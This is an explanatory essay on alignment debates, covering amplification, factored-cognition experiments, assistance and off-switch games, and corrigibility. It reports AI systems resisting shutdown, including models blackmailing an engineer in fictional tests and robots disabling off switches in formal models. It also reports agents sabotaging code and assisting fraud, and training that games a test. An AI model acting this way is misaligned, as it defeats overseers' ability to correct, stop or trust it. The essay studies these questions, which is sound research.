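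Yudkowsky reports that Christiano had described the big team as people who live for a single day and route messages to each other, with nobody seeing the global picture. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy". He asked how workers who can just about learn algebra in a day would invent Hessian-free optimization, a neural network training method that uses fairly advanced calculus. As far as he could see, they would have to run some powerful program that they didn't understand, and their good intentions wouldn't affect what it did.

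Christiano replied that he had never argued that a system of aligned parts must be aligned. He thought misalignment comes from particular optimization pressures, such as a search through a great many possibilities for whatever scores highest. He wanted to build weak agents with no such search inside them, combine them in ways that add capability without introducing one, and repeat. He accepted that aligned agents could set off an unaligned search, "and then we're back to square one". Whether they can avoid this depends on how far thinking can be decomposed, which he hoped to settle by finding and testing simple tasks on which he and Yudkowsky expected different results.

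They also disagreed about AlphaGo Zero, Google DeepMind's Go program, as a precedent. It has a network that suggests moves and a search that improves on them. The network then learns to imitate the improved moves, which looks very much like amplification and distillation. But in Go the rules determine who has won, so each round of improvement stays tied to winning. Amplification has no outside score, so if longer thinking stops improving the model's judgements, nothing in the procedure will correct it. Yudkowsky concluded that amplification can work only if the thing being amplified would become very smart given unlimited time.

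Christiano agreed that amplification could do no better than letting a person think for as long as they liked. This didn't worry him, because he expected people to reach good enough answers eventually, even in short shifts. Yudkowsky wasn't sure that a system of people with IQs of 90 who each live for a day would ever invent fire or the wheel. He was happier with a civilization of long-lived Paul Christianos, but the plan couldn't use one because nobody could collect enough examples of people working for a month at a time.

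### X and only X

Suppose people want a program that solves Rubik's cubes. They can run any candidate and count its moves, so it is easy to train an AI to write good ones. It is much harder to check that the AI wrote the program only to solve cubes. In Yudkowsky's example, the program also uses the computer's memory chips to send mobile-phone signals. More generally, people can test whether a program does what they want, but they also want it to do nothing else in secret. Yudkowsky thought such difficulties could easily add two years to a careful team's development time, while a careless team would go straight ahead.

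If an AI could imitate a trustworthy person exactly, the X-and-only-X problem would disappear, because the AI's output would have the properties of that person's work and no others. This idea excited Yudkowsky more than any other in Christiano's research. Christiano agreed that perfect imitation would work, but said he thought it implausible and wasn't relying on it. In 2019 he said in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* that he normally pictured distillation as training on a reward that the overseer defines, which is the kind of training in which the problem arises.

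He planned to solve it in two parts. One was informed oversight, in which a smarter overseer, provided by amplification, would see enough of a weaker model's reasoning to notice when an action has a harmful side effect. The other was reliability. Researchers would look for situations in which a model is especially likely to behave badly, prove that it won't behave badly, or understand its internals well enough to see why it won't. He considered both to be hard problems, in addition to making amplification work. If Yudkowsky could convince him that either was impossible, he wrote, he would be "largely convinced that I'm doomed".

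### Imperfect imitation

Yudkowsky said the kind of error determines how quickly safety falls off as an imitation gets less exact. An agent identical to Christiano but 5 IQ points duller would be almost as safe as Christiano. But if people know only that a judge can't tell the agent from a human, they have no protection against flaws the judge would miss.

He also argued that imitating someone at a task takes more ability than outperforming them. It is easier to write a Go program that beats the nineteenth-century master Shusaku than one whose games a scholar would mistake for Shusaku's. People are much smarter than pocket calculators, yet they can't imitate one without pencil and paper. So an AI that can faithfully imitate even a rather dull person for a day must already be very powerful, and the next model has to imitate an entire organization of such people. Yudkowsky thought that anyone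 who had such an AI had already solved the alignment problem if they could trust it to do the imitating, and was already in danger if they couldn't.

This objection applies to the base of the induction as well as its later steps. In 2017, Buck Shlegeris had guessed that Yudkowsky would say something similar, that the learner behind even a very dumb aligned model might have to be strong enough to contain dangerous goals of its own. Christiano answered that the first step would use a subhuman AI much like existing ones, so anyone who thought this impossible should be able to say which existing systems couldn't do it.

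In 2018 Christiano agreed that good imitation is harder than good performance, and he said this was why he needed oversight and reliability. His imitations could "mess up all over the place" as long as they failed through incompetence. He wanted a setup in which making a model much dumber wouldn't make it less aligned, and amplification would then have to make up for the mistakes. Yudkowsky's worry about error is much less serious if errors usually come from incompetence. Neither had evidence that they do, and the AI systems of the time couldn't have provided much.

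### The price of an honest predictor

Yudkowsky recalled an older scheme of Christiano's for getting honest imitation from untrusted AIs. Developers would train a million predictors of human behaviour, varied enough that at least one had faithful prediction as its only goal. When the predictors disagreed, a real person would do the task, and the developers would discard those that had been wrong. Yudkowsky estimated that this would make the system a million times more expensive to run.

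He then estimated how many checks it would take. Suppose the big team sends a quadrillion messages, and an attacker can corrupt the outcome by changing a billion of them, or one in a million. A dishonest predictor can then be honest almost all the time. It only has to move a millionth of its probability from true messages to false ones, so each check multiplies its odds against an honest predictor by 0.999999. After n checks the odds have shrunk to

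(1 − 1/1,000,000)ⁿ ≈ e^(−n/1,000,000)

of their starting value. A million checks divide them by only 2.7, and it takes 7 million to divide them by about 1,000. With a million predictors in the running, some will also gamble on details that are as uncertain as coin flips, and the lucky ones will gain a thousandfold advantage. Allowing for this doubles the figure to 14 million. Since a check means a day of somebody's thinking, that comes to about 38,000 years of work. Yudkowsky suspected, without being sure, that developers would have to pay this price again for every bad predictor.

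Christiano's best guess was that the number of checks per bad predictor could be constant (O(1)) under plausible assumptions. He gave no proof and said only that "we are good at tricky math problems". He had already become pessimistic about the scheme because he thought even a million predictors wouldn't be enough, and he now preferred checking models directly. Yudkowsky also softened his claim, adding that after five more minutes' thought he perhaps saw a way to use fewer samples. This part of the exchange had the most arithmetic and was the easiest for a mathematician to settle, but it mattered least to the outcome.

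### What each would have accepted

Near the end, Yudkowsky listed what he would have to believe before taking a practical interest in amplification. Developers would need AIs good enough to imitate people, and to imitate teams of imitated people, before someone else's unaligned AI ended the world. The imitations would have to stay good despite their errors. Together they would need enough power for a pivotal act, and the good intentions of the parts would have to determine what the whole system did. Finally, developers would need a way to trust the imitating AI, or to get honest work out of many AIs they didn't trust, without needing too many samples or too much computing.

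Yudkowsky wanted a slowdown closer to 20-fold than to a million-fold, because he didn't believe any project could be a million times ahead of its rivals. Christiano agreed that a million-fold slowdown was too large, but thought that even a 10-fold slowdown was "almost totally doomed".

| | Yudkowsky | Christiano |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI must be able to do | Perform a pivotal act | Compete with unaligned AI in general |
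| Tolerable slowdown | Around 20-fold | Well below 10-fold |
| People whose work it may need | About 100 trusted people, or millions with a credible way to organize them | A million would not rule it out |
| AIs that the first AI builds | Largely part of the problem | Mostly a problem for the first AI |

Christiano set a stricter standard for efficiency than Yudkowsky did, because a project with a large lead can use a slow AI for one decisive act, but developers who are competing can't rely on one. Yudkowsky still expected amplification to fail, even though his efficiency standard was lower.

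### The win state

The bottom row of the table comes from the August 2019 interview, in which AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, asked Christiano whether he and MIRI were talking about the same problem. He thought they probably were, at least on the question of whether an AI is trying to destroy everything. If they were given a collection of AIs and knew exactly how each would behave, he and MIRI would probably agree on which were aligned. But he added, "We don't agree more broadly about what constitutes a win state". Unlike his, MIRI's win state included having resolved a whole list of future challenges.

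The clearest example was an AI that builds an unaligned AI, a case Christiano's 2018 definition had already excluded. Christiano said this was the first AI's fault and that preventing it was "not my job", whereas MIRI would say it was MIRI's job. He wanted to leave the next generation of intelligences, mostly AIs, in about as good a position as people were in when they built those AIs.

He gave two reasons. One was that the first AI would be much smarter than people and would have a fair chance of solving the problem, so work done now was less likely to make the difference. The other was that researchers do better with a problem that has clear boundaries. For example, an AI might make mistakes while building a nuclear reactor, but some of the work of preventing them belongs to people who understand nuclear waste.

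The two sides had argued about the name of the problem. MIRI used "aligned AI" to mean an AI that produces good outcomes when people run it, and Christiano strongly objected to that definition. After what he called a "long obnoxious back and forth", he mostly switched to "intent alignment".

Christiano also expected MIRI to be more willing to settle for an AI that does one thing. People at MIRI had described their goal as an AI that could copy a strawberry without disturbing much else. He thought an aligned AI should be able to do that, and that there were probably many ways to build one that could. But the task doesn't test competitiveness, because it is odd to ask whether somebody else's AI would copy the strawberry better.

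These are differences in criteria, and Christiano said that much of his greater optimism came from defining the problem more narrowly. He estimated that misalignment would reduce the future's expected value by roughly 10%, a figure he described as made up, and which excluded much of what other people worry about. His figure therefore differs from a MIRI researcher's partly because the two cover different risks.

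But in the same interview he described "a huge amount of disagreement" over how hard the problem is. He saw at least a one-in-three chance that researchers would solve it completely on paper in advance, and thought MIRI's figure was close to zero. He also thought that people could probably breed a docile, friendly animal slightly smarter than humans. As he understood it, MIRI's answer was that such a creature wouldn't stay friendly through radical changes in its intelligence. He didn't see why it would need to, if it could help people breed a slightly smarter friendly creature, which could then help them breed the next.

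The same induction explains why Christiano could leave later AIs out of his win state. If every generation is trustworthy and a little smarter than the last, people only have to get the first one right. Someone who expects friendliness to be lost along the way has to worry about every generation. The two win states are different goals, but they differ on this point largely because the two sides disagree about facts. The evidence for MIRI's position is secondhand, since the interview gives only Christiano's account of it.

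### "Almost entirely technical"

Christiano had given a different diagnosis in 2018, when he wrote that the disagreement was "almost entirely technical". This is evidence against the idea that he and Yudkowsky mainly wanted different things, but the context weakens it. Yudkowsky had just said that he didn't believe in good governments running alignment schemes with millions of participants, and he worried that saying so might make the disagreement look political and hide his technical objections. Christiano was agreeing that politics wasn't the issue, and he had no reason to discuss win states then.

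It was also somewhat unclear what a proposal had to achieve at this stage. Yudkowsky concluded that amplification was fundamentally not a way to get a powerful aligned AI unless people already had an aligned superintelligence. Christiano answered that nobody was claiming to be done, and that the main question was which directions were most promising. He thought agent foundations faced most of the same difficulties, and working on logical uncertainty looked to him like "procrastinating on the key difficulties".

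Yudkowsky said that an idea which squarely attacks even one difficulty is a large achievement. He didn't demand a finished solution, and said he couldn't name a MIRI paper that would align an AI either. He recommended giving Christiano as much money as he could use. So the two agreed that amplification deserved funding as research, but disagreed about whether it could ever become a working method.

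### Experiments on factored cognition

Christiano had offered to test whether thinking can be decomposed, and by the end of 2018 people had begun testing this. In *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, Goldhaber and Evans describe an experiment that ran from September to November 2018. Programmers worked on math puzzles in a chain, and each had ten minutes before passing notes and code to someone who hadn't seen the problem. The 103 volunteers started 40 problems and solved four.

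In the longest chain, 41 people worked on one puzzle, and none removed a one-line bug that probably contributed to the attempt's failure. Ten minutes wasn't enough to understand the program and find the mistake. One player recalled opening ten-page documents with no clear next step, and making the most progress when an earlier player had left a small, self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

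Goldhaber said afterwards that there wasn't much to conclude. The volunteers spent 48 hours in total, only 72 minutes per problem, and one person working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes. The chain was also a poor model of amplification, which works as a tree. Someone at the top splits the question, and many helpers answer the parts independently.

Ought's next experiment, described in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020), structured arguments as trees. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then supported the claim with subclaims and short quotations, and a second expert added quotations on the other side. Judges who hadn't read the review each saw a single step of the argument and estimated how likely it was to hold. A claim passed only if all of its steps did.

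Without any argument, participants judged 20 of 51 claims correctly, so they had no useful prior knowledge. With two levels of argument, and the best settings for combining judgements, they accepted 11 of the 49 claims in the analysis, 10 of which were true. But they rejected 14 of the 24 true claims. Overall, they judged 69% of the claims correctly, while rejecting every claim would have been correct 51% of the time.

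Ought picked these settings after seeing the data, and two other settings it reported gave 59% and 55%. It called the method brittle because judges who saw the same step often disagreed widely. The data also didn't show whether two levels of argument were better than one, the comparison that matters most for a method that depends on adding levels.

Hiding the context directly caused some of the mistakes. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The supporting quotations mentioned "rich kids" and "slumming brats", by which the reviewer meant immature people in their twenties. The evidence for this was scattered across the review, so the second expert couldn't rebut the claim with a short quotation.

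Language models also had trouble. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, had GPT-3 do arithmetic in nested steps and found that it made more mistakes as the nesting got deeper. The answer depends on every step, so if each step has a 95% chance of being right, a chain of 20 succeeds only 36% of the time unless something catches the errors.

John Wentworth thought all of this was predictable. In a 2022 piece that he presented as a deliberately uncharitable rant, he argued that anyone who has worked in a real company knows how badly people split up intellectual work. An engineer who agreed with him recalled that the best fix for a laser problem was sometimes a different algorithm, which nobody would find unless one person understood both lasers and algorithms. Wentworth also expected that, even if every worker was honest, the answers reaching the top of a very large tree would be the most persuasive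 ones, whether or not they were true.

Rohin Shah disagreed with Wentworth, although Shah had predicted that the relay would go badly. He argued that real organizations differ from amplification in important ways. Their members have their own aims, which copies of one well-trained model might not. Developers could work out a good way of cooperating once and give it to every copy. After 100 rounds with two subquestions each, the model approximates a team of 2¹⁰⁰ workers, which could use strategies that no human organization has tried. Wentworth replied that organizations seem to get worse as they grow, and that nobody had given a reason to expect them to get better at enormous sizes.

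So a failed relay couldn't show whether the pessimist or the optimist was right, since both had expected it. Shah's explanation was that Ought had chosen the hardest cases, where success would have supported an argument for safety but failure wouldn't have refuted factored cognition. Testing those cases is reasonable when looking for a breakthrough, but it doesn't work well for resolving a disagreement.

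### What remains of amplification

According to Wentworth, he asked Christiano in 2019 what he would do if Ought's experiments failed, and Christiano said he would go back to more foundational research. By 2021 Christiano was concentrating on theory and worst-case reasoning. Ought turned to software and in 2022 released a library and a tutorial for writing programs that combine many calls to a language model.

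A less ambitious form of the idea survives in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's account of its strategy. The strategy includes "amplified oversight", which means using AI to help people judge work they couldn't judge unaided. Together with robust training, this is meant to produce an aligned model. A second line of defence, which includes monitoring and limits on access, is meant to reduce the harm if the model is misaligned anyway.

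In Christiano's induction, one bad step could corrupt every model after it. DeepMind's plan allows for amplified oversight to fail some of the time, so the method can be useful even if Yudkowsky was right that it isn't enough on its own. Shah, who works on safety at DeepMind, has higher hopes for it. In rohinmshah's Shortform, he rejects the view that nothing in the plan could scale to powerful AI and names amplified oversight as his first counterexample.

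The induction has also outlasted the method. Leike's aim in 2026 is a trusted model that does alignment research and then aligns its successors. This depends on the same hope that each generation can confirm the next is trustworthy, but it doesn't require anyone to build the stronger system out of small steps that a person could follow.

### Would a shared target have helped?

If Christiano had accepted Yudkowsky's target of one pivotal act at up to a 20-fold slowdown, his task would have become easier, because he already thought there were many ways to build a very smart agent that could do one thing safely. Yudkowsky would still have rejected amplification, because he thought an AI able to imitate people well enough is already dangerous, and allowing more computing time doesn't change that.

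Suppose Yudkowsky had instead accepted Christiano's target, which sets a stricter limit on overhead and leaves out later AIs. Leaving out later AIs would have made him very little more optimistic, since he expected the trouble to start inside the first powerful model, and the stricter limit would have made him more pessimistic. The two would have disagreed about whether amplification can work under either target, so that dispute was about facts. The win-state passage explains part of a different disagreement, about how worried to be about AI in general.

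An unclear criterion did cause trouble when it came to testing the disagreement. Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about a factual question, whether people can decompose difficult thinking without losing control of it, and Christiano wanted to test it. Inventing a new training algorithm was far beyond the AI of 2018, so he asked Yudkowsky to be more precise about what he expected to work and what he didn't. They never agreed on an easier task whose failure would count against Christiano or whose success would count against Yudkowsky, so when experiments later gave disappointing results, people on both sides could keep their original views.

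## Reward learning: what an AI that learns human values would solve

Much of the argument about reward learning has concerned a family of mathematical models from the University of California, Berkeley, where Stuart Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). The models are precise, and critics have mostly accepted the theorems but disagreed with Russell's group about what an AI built on these models would be good for.

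### The assistance game

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a machine receives a reward and looks for behaviour that earns more of it. In inverse reinforcement learning, the machine watches somebody's behaviour and infers what reward they are pursuing. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, saw two flaws in relying on this for alignment. A robot that watches people in the morning and infers that coffee is rewarding could end up wanting coffee for itself, when it should make coffee for them. The technique also assumes that people act as if nobody were learning from them, and someone who makes coffee as efficiently as possible isn't teaching very well.

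They proposed cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, now better known as the assistance game. A human and a robot each choose actions, and both receive the reward

R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ)

Here s is the state of the world, aᴴ and aᴿ are the human's and the robot's actions, and θ is what the human values. The human knows θ, while the robot starts with only a prior, a probability distribution over what θ might be. Because they share the reward, the human gains by teaching and the robot gains by learning, so no one has to program teaching or learning as a goal.

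In one example, a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. She makes two items first, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52, so she slightly prefers paperclips. If she makes two paperclips, the robot learns only that she prefers them. It will probably make 90, which are worth 46.8 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.04, but a robot that infers she values the two almost equally will make 50 of each, worth 50.

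*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves a more general limit on what a robot can learn by watching. Suppose an action is the only best choice under a person's true goal, but is tied for best with one other action under a second goal. If the robot initially assigns the two goals equal probability, seeing a perfectly rational person take the action raises the probability of the true goal to only two-thirds.

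Hadfield-Menell and colleagues presented the game as a formal definition of the alignment problem. Anyone building a robot to play it still has to decide which values of θ are possible, how likely each is, and how people's choices depend on θ. Most of the later criticism is about what happens when these assumptions are wrong.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) used the same approach to study whether an AI would let people switch it off. A robot with a fixed goal usually has a reason to resist, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. In the game, the robot can act immediately, bypassing the human; switch itself off, for a payoff of 0; or announce its plan and wait for the human to either allow the action or switch the robot off.

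Suppose the robot thinks its planned action has a 60% chance of being worth +1 to the human and a 40% chance of being worth −1, and the human knows which it is.

| What the robot does | If the action is good (60%) | If the action is bad (40%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts immediately | +1 | −1 | 0.2 |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Announces the action and waits | +1 | 0 | 0.6 |

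Waiting is best because the human stops the action exactly when it would do harm. Let p be the probability the robot gives to the action being good. If p is at least one half, acting is worth 2p − 1 and waiting is worth p, so the advantage of waiting is

p − (2p − 1) = 1 − p

This is 0.4 in the example. It falls to 0.01 when the robot is 99% sure and to zero when it is certain, which leaves it no reason to defer. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) used a different model in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* and also concluded that an AI will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the human wants.

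The human's decision also has to depend on whether the action is good. If the switch went off at random half the time, waiting would be worth only 0.1 and the robot would do better to act. Real people are somewhere between random and perfect. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting is worth p − e, so the robot should wait only when e is smaller than 1 − p, its own chance of being wrong. A robot that is 60% sure the action is good should wait for a human who errs less than 40% of the time, but one that is 99% sure should wait only if the human errs less than 1% of the time.

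Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think a robot is sometimes right to ignore people. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. They also found that too much uncertainty makes a robot less useful, especially when it has many options, so designers can't simply make it as uncertain as possible. They noted that their model left out both errors in the robot's assumptions and ways of learning what the human wants other than through the off switch, and critics built an objection on each omission.

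### Errors in the reward model

Russell's group studied the first omission. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) showed that a robot which infers what people want can do better than one which always obeys, as long as people sometimes give bad orders and the robot's model is right. But if the model leaves out something people care about, the robot disobeys too often. For example, a cleaning robot that doesn't know its owner cares about noise will treat a midnight order to stop as a mistake. Including irrelevant features makes the robot more obedient. Milli and colleagues concluded that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that designers should make them err on the side of obedience for now.

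*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a worse error. In its game, a safe action is worth 1 and a risky one is worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. In one robot out of ten, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus. The faulty robot calculates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54, both more than 1, so it takes that action whatever people tell it and whatever it learns about θ. When θ is 1, the human loses 50. This happens 5% of the time, for an average loss of 2.5, and no possible gain in the game is larger than 2, so the human should expect to lose however they play.

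Adding a shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty robot expects more reward from continuing. If the programmers force it to obey the command, the human can order the safe action and shut the robot down when it disobeys, which is worth 0.9 on average. But this fails if the robot can find a way around the button. Carey considered rewarding the robot for accepting shutdown. A large reward makes a working robot shut down as well. A reward equal to what the robot would have received by continuing works if avoiding the button reduces its total reward, but not if avoiding it increases that total even slightly, for instance because the robot can use the button's parts for something else.

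Carey, whose research MIRI funded, concluded that a shutdown button should be a last resort that works after everything else has failed. He wanted a small module whose code people could rigorously verify, in a system with no incentive to remove it. He accepted that the off-switch theorems apply when the prior and reward function contain no errors, but he thought this condition unrealistic.

### Fully updated deference

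The second omission leads to what MIRI calls the problem of fully updated deference. Suppose the robot in the 60/40 example can find out by itself whether its action is good, provided it stays on. It can disable the switch, investigate, and act only if the action is good. This is worth 0.6, the same as waiting for a human who is never wrong. If the human errs 5% of the time, waiting is worth only 0.55, so the robot has no reason to let people switch it off, even though it still has a reason to learn from them.

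This does no harm in the example, where the robot only does good things. It becomes a problem if the robot comes to hold wrong beliefs about human values. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with an AI that thinks people want either blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and its programmers run for the off switch. The AI now knows that blue paperclips were a mistake. Letting the programmers take over might be a good option, since they will pursue the right goal, but the AI can do even better by stopping them, finding out which colour they like, and then filling the universe with red paperclips.

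The essay reproduces a short exchange between Russell and Yudkowsky about this. Russell objected that MIRI's AI becomes certain of something terrible only because its prior limits what people could want to three kinds of office supplies. He said that with a broad prior, the AI would stay uncertain, act cautiously and ask permission. Yudkowsky answered that even an uncertain AI will stop investigating when more evidence isn't worth the effort of gathering it, and then do whatever scores best on average across the remaining possibilities. If it can predict this, it has a reason to protect itself now. Yudkowsky expected that acting on that average would destroy everything people value, for any learning rule they know how to write down.

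An AI could run out of useful evidence while still uncertain. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites a result that behaviour alone can't reveal both what people want and how rational they are. A chess player who loses every game may be trying to win and playing badly, or trying to lose and playing well. Watching more games won't show which, so the AI's answer will depend on what its programmers assumed. This supports one step of Yudkowsky's argument, but it doesn't show that the remaining error would be catastrophic, which is the step Russell rejected.

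Russell also argued that a small error might not matter. If the AI's goal differed from the true one by 0.1%, and people got at least 99.9% of what they could have had, they would probably still do far better than through their own efforts. But Russell is measuring the error by its results. Yudkowsky worries that a goal that looks almost right on paper could have terrible results when a very powerful AI maximizes it, so Russell is assuming much of what they were arguing about.

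Russell and Yudkowsky came closest to agreeing on whether it is progress to have an AI learn human values instead of having people write them down. Russell compared it to writing a square-root algorithm and proving it correct, which is much easier than guessing the root of a trillion-digit number. Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning human values is almost certainly simpler than the values themselves. He thought learning values was progress towards an AI so good that nobody needs to correct it, but not towards one that people can correct.

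### Three goals under one name

Yudkowsky was separating two goals that people often discuss together, and there is also a third. In ambitious value learning, the AI learns everything people value, well enough that they could hand over control. Yudkowsky calls the result a Sovereign. In narrow value learning, the AI learns what somebody wants in a limited setting, well enough to be a good assistant. Researchers have done this with helicopter aerobatics, where an AI inferred what a skilled pilot was aiming for and then flew the helicopter itself. The remaining goal is corrigibility, where people can still correct or stop the AI while it is wrong about their values.

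| Objection | Ambitious value learning | Narrow value learning | Corrigibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| People have no single, consistent set of values to learn | Serious | Minor | Minor |
| Values learned today may not fit a world that AI has changed | Serious | Minor | Minor |
| An error in the reward model removes the reason to obey | Serious | Depends on the stakes | Serious |
| A fully updated AI has no reason to defer | Minor | Depends on how powerful the AI is | Serious |

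*The Specification Trap* (2025) makes the first two objections. It draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that some human values can't be measured on a common scale. If he was right, there is no true utility function for an AI to find, and being uncertain about which one is correct doesn't help. This would be a serious problem for a Sovereign, but an AI can help someone with their accounts without a theory of how to trade liberty against equality.

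Fully updated deference, by contrast, does little to undermine the ambitious goal, because people would have no reason to switch off an AI that had learned what they value. But it is a serious objection for anyone who hoped that uncertainty would make an AI safe before it had learned the right values.

Russell may have wanted something between these. After discussing the question with him, Christiano understood him to think that inferring people's goals might be too hard in the limit, but that cognitive science could perhaps keep up with AI. At each stage, people would then have a good enough account of human values for the AI of the time. Reward learning would be a stopgap, or a series of them, and an argument about what happens in the limit would have less force against it. Christiano had a different doubt. He thought an AI was very unlikely to kill everyone out of uncertainty about what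 people want, since it is fairly obvious that they don't want to be killed.

Some recent work on corrigibility relies less on uncertainty. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), an AI repeatedly chooses whether to act alone or ask, and its reason to ask comes from rewards it learns during training. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) shows that a small set of built-in utilities can guarantee corrigibility in a version of the off-switch game where neither side sees everything. Programmers still have to implement those utilities correctly, but that is closer to building Carey's small verified module than to building a complete model of human values.

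### The "Berkeley Model"

Grietzer (2024), writing for the AI Objectives Institute, criticized a way of thinking about alignment that the institute calls the Berkeley Model and traces to CHAI in the late 2010s. In this model, an advanced AI has either a human utility function or a motive to take over, so teaching it human values is practically necessary to prevent a takeover and practically sufficient for a good future. Grietzer thinks this treats one of several problems that people call alignment as if it were all of them.

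One of the three assumptions the essay criticizes is that researchers can work out how to give an AI values without deciding which values to give it. Grietzer argues that a training method may suit some values and make others almost unreachable, so people who choose a method have also partly chosen the values.

People can be kind and helpful to their friends without fully knowing what their friends care about, so an AI doesn't need complete knowledge of human values to do the same. Such knowledge wouldn't be enough either, because an AI can understand values without caring about them. Both points count against the view that learning a human utility function is the main difficulty. Grietzer adds that a real AI product combines a model, its training, its instructions, an interface and its users' habits, and that the behaviour of the whole may matter more than the values of any one part.

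The last assumption is that the surrounding economy and politics can be ignored. The institute's late founder, Peter Eckersley, worried that markets would favour powerful AI that maximizes profit at the public's expense. A company could fully control such an AI and still do great harm with it.

The Berkeley Model is not a very fair description of the assistance game. The example of helping friends counts against ambitious value learning but is a good argument for narrow value learning, and the robot in the game also helps somebody whose wishes it doesn't fully know. Grietzer's criticism is better read as aimed at the strategic thinking that developed around these models. The institute says that the assumptions are no longer as dominant in technical research but still influence strategy. Its point about companies also applies to narrow value learning, since even a perfect assistant does only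 as much good as the person or organization it assists.

### What GPT-4 was supposed to refute

By 2023 the language model GPT-4 could give sensible answers to ordinary moral questions and usually did what its users meant. Some people thought this refuted MIRI's earlier warnings. MIRI's researchers, as their critics understood them, replied that they had always expected a capable AI to understand human values, and that the hard part was getting it to care about them.

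Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that this answer left out a separate problem. Before an AI can pursue the right values, people need an explicit function that rates how good any outcome is. An AI that understands human values doesn't necessarily give them that function, because it might lie or stay silent. Barnett said that MIRI had expected this problem to be hard too. He took GPT-4 as evidence that it wasn't, because people could ask the model whether an outcome was good, and he thought its answers were approaching the reliability of an average person's. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values.

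The old texts offer some support to each side. Soares wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a 2017 talk he described how Mickey Mouse, in Disney's *Fantasia*, orders a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room, which he called fairly realistic for fictional AI. The first difficulty he mentioned was that Mickey's instructions left out other things Mickey cared about. But MIRI warned in its technical agenda that it isn't enough for an AI to work out the intended goals. People, for example, use contraception even though they know what natural selection "intended" sex for.

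Barnett's standard is not quite consistent. He defines the problem as finding a function that an AI could safely optimize, but then counts a function as adequate if it is about as good as human judgement. A function could agree with an average person about ordinary situations and be badly wrong about a few strange ones, and a powerful AI that searches for the highest score is likely to end up in one of those. Barnett anticipated this objection and answered that Yudkowsky, in one of his early essays, had asked only for the judgements a person would make. In that essay, someone wishes for their mother to be further from the centre of a burning building, and the wish-granter achieves this without keeping her safe. Yudkowsky has since added a note disputing how people read the essay, but one reviewer of Barnett's post found the note implausible.

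A year later, Barnett wrote that his language had been careless. He restated his point, which was that many people in AI safety around 2015 had expected a general AI to follow a slightly wrong goal to the letter, whereas language models mostly do what people mean. Another reviewer called the post extremely important but said the discussion had "essentially failed to make progress".

### Knowing values and acting on them

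Later experiments give more evidence on whether an AI that understands human values will act on them. In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several developers sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid shutdown. Language models can easily explain why blackmail is wrong, so ignorance of human values probably doesn't account for this behavior.

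In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried several ways of improving the behaviour of older Claude models. Training a model on cases similar to those in a test of misbehaviour improved its results on that test but not in separate audits. *AI Safety at the Frontier* points out that this is risky because it makes the test a worse guide to how the model behaves elsewhere. Training a model to advise people about their ethical dilemmas worked much better, and reduced the model's own misbehaviour on the test to about zero. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why, also helped.

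Other results are less encouraging. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* compared training on documents about aligned AI with training on ones about misaligned AI, and found no substantial difference in realistic chat and agent tests. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) still found frontier models sabotaging code and assisting fraud while acting as autonomous agents.

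These findings support MIRI's distinction between understanding values and caring about them. One fairly simple kind of training nearly closed the gap between the two on one test, so the findings don't show that closing it is impossible. They also don't fully support Barnett's view that the worry about slightly wrong goals was misguided, because an agent that games the checks on its task somewhat resembles Mickey's broom, though the agent may know perfectly well what people wanted.

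### Three disputes, three answers

Carey's disagreement with Russell's group mostly disappears when both use the same criterion for success. Carey agrees that the theorems apply if an AI only has to defer when its model of human values is correct. A stricter criterion is that the AI must obey a shutdown command even when its model is badly wrong, and Milli and colleagues had already found that such errors make robots disobedient. Carey and Russell's group were working towards different goals, and Carey thought it quite feasible to use the Berkeley framework to describe a system that met his standard.

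Russell and Yudkowsky would still disagree. Yudkowsky's criterion is that people can correct the AI even after its programmers have made a mistake. For Russell, it was enough that the AI do better for people than they could do by themselves, but Yudkowsky expected it to fail catastrophically even by that standard. Russell accepted that an AI with a fixed goal won't want people to switch it off, but he denied that a sensible prior would produce such an AI. So they disagree about a factual question, whether anyone can write a prior and a learning rule that keep the AI's errors small or correctable. Their different goals still made the dispute harder to discuss. Russell said he had trouble responding because MIRI's argument "seems to misunderstand the CHAI proposal".

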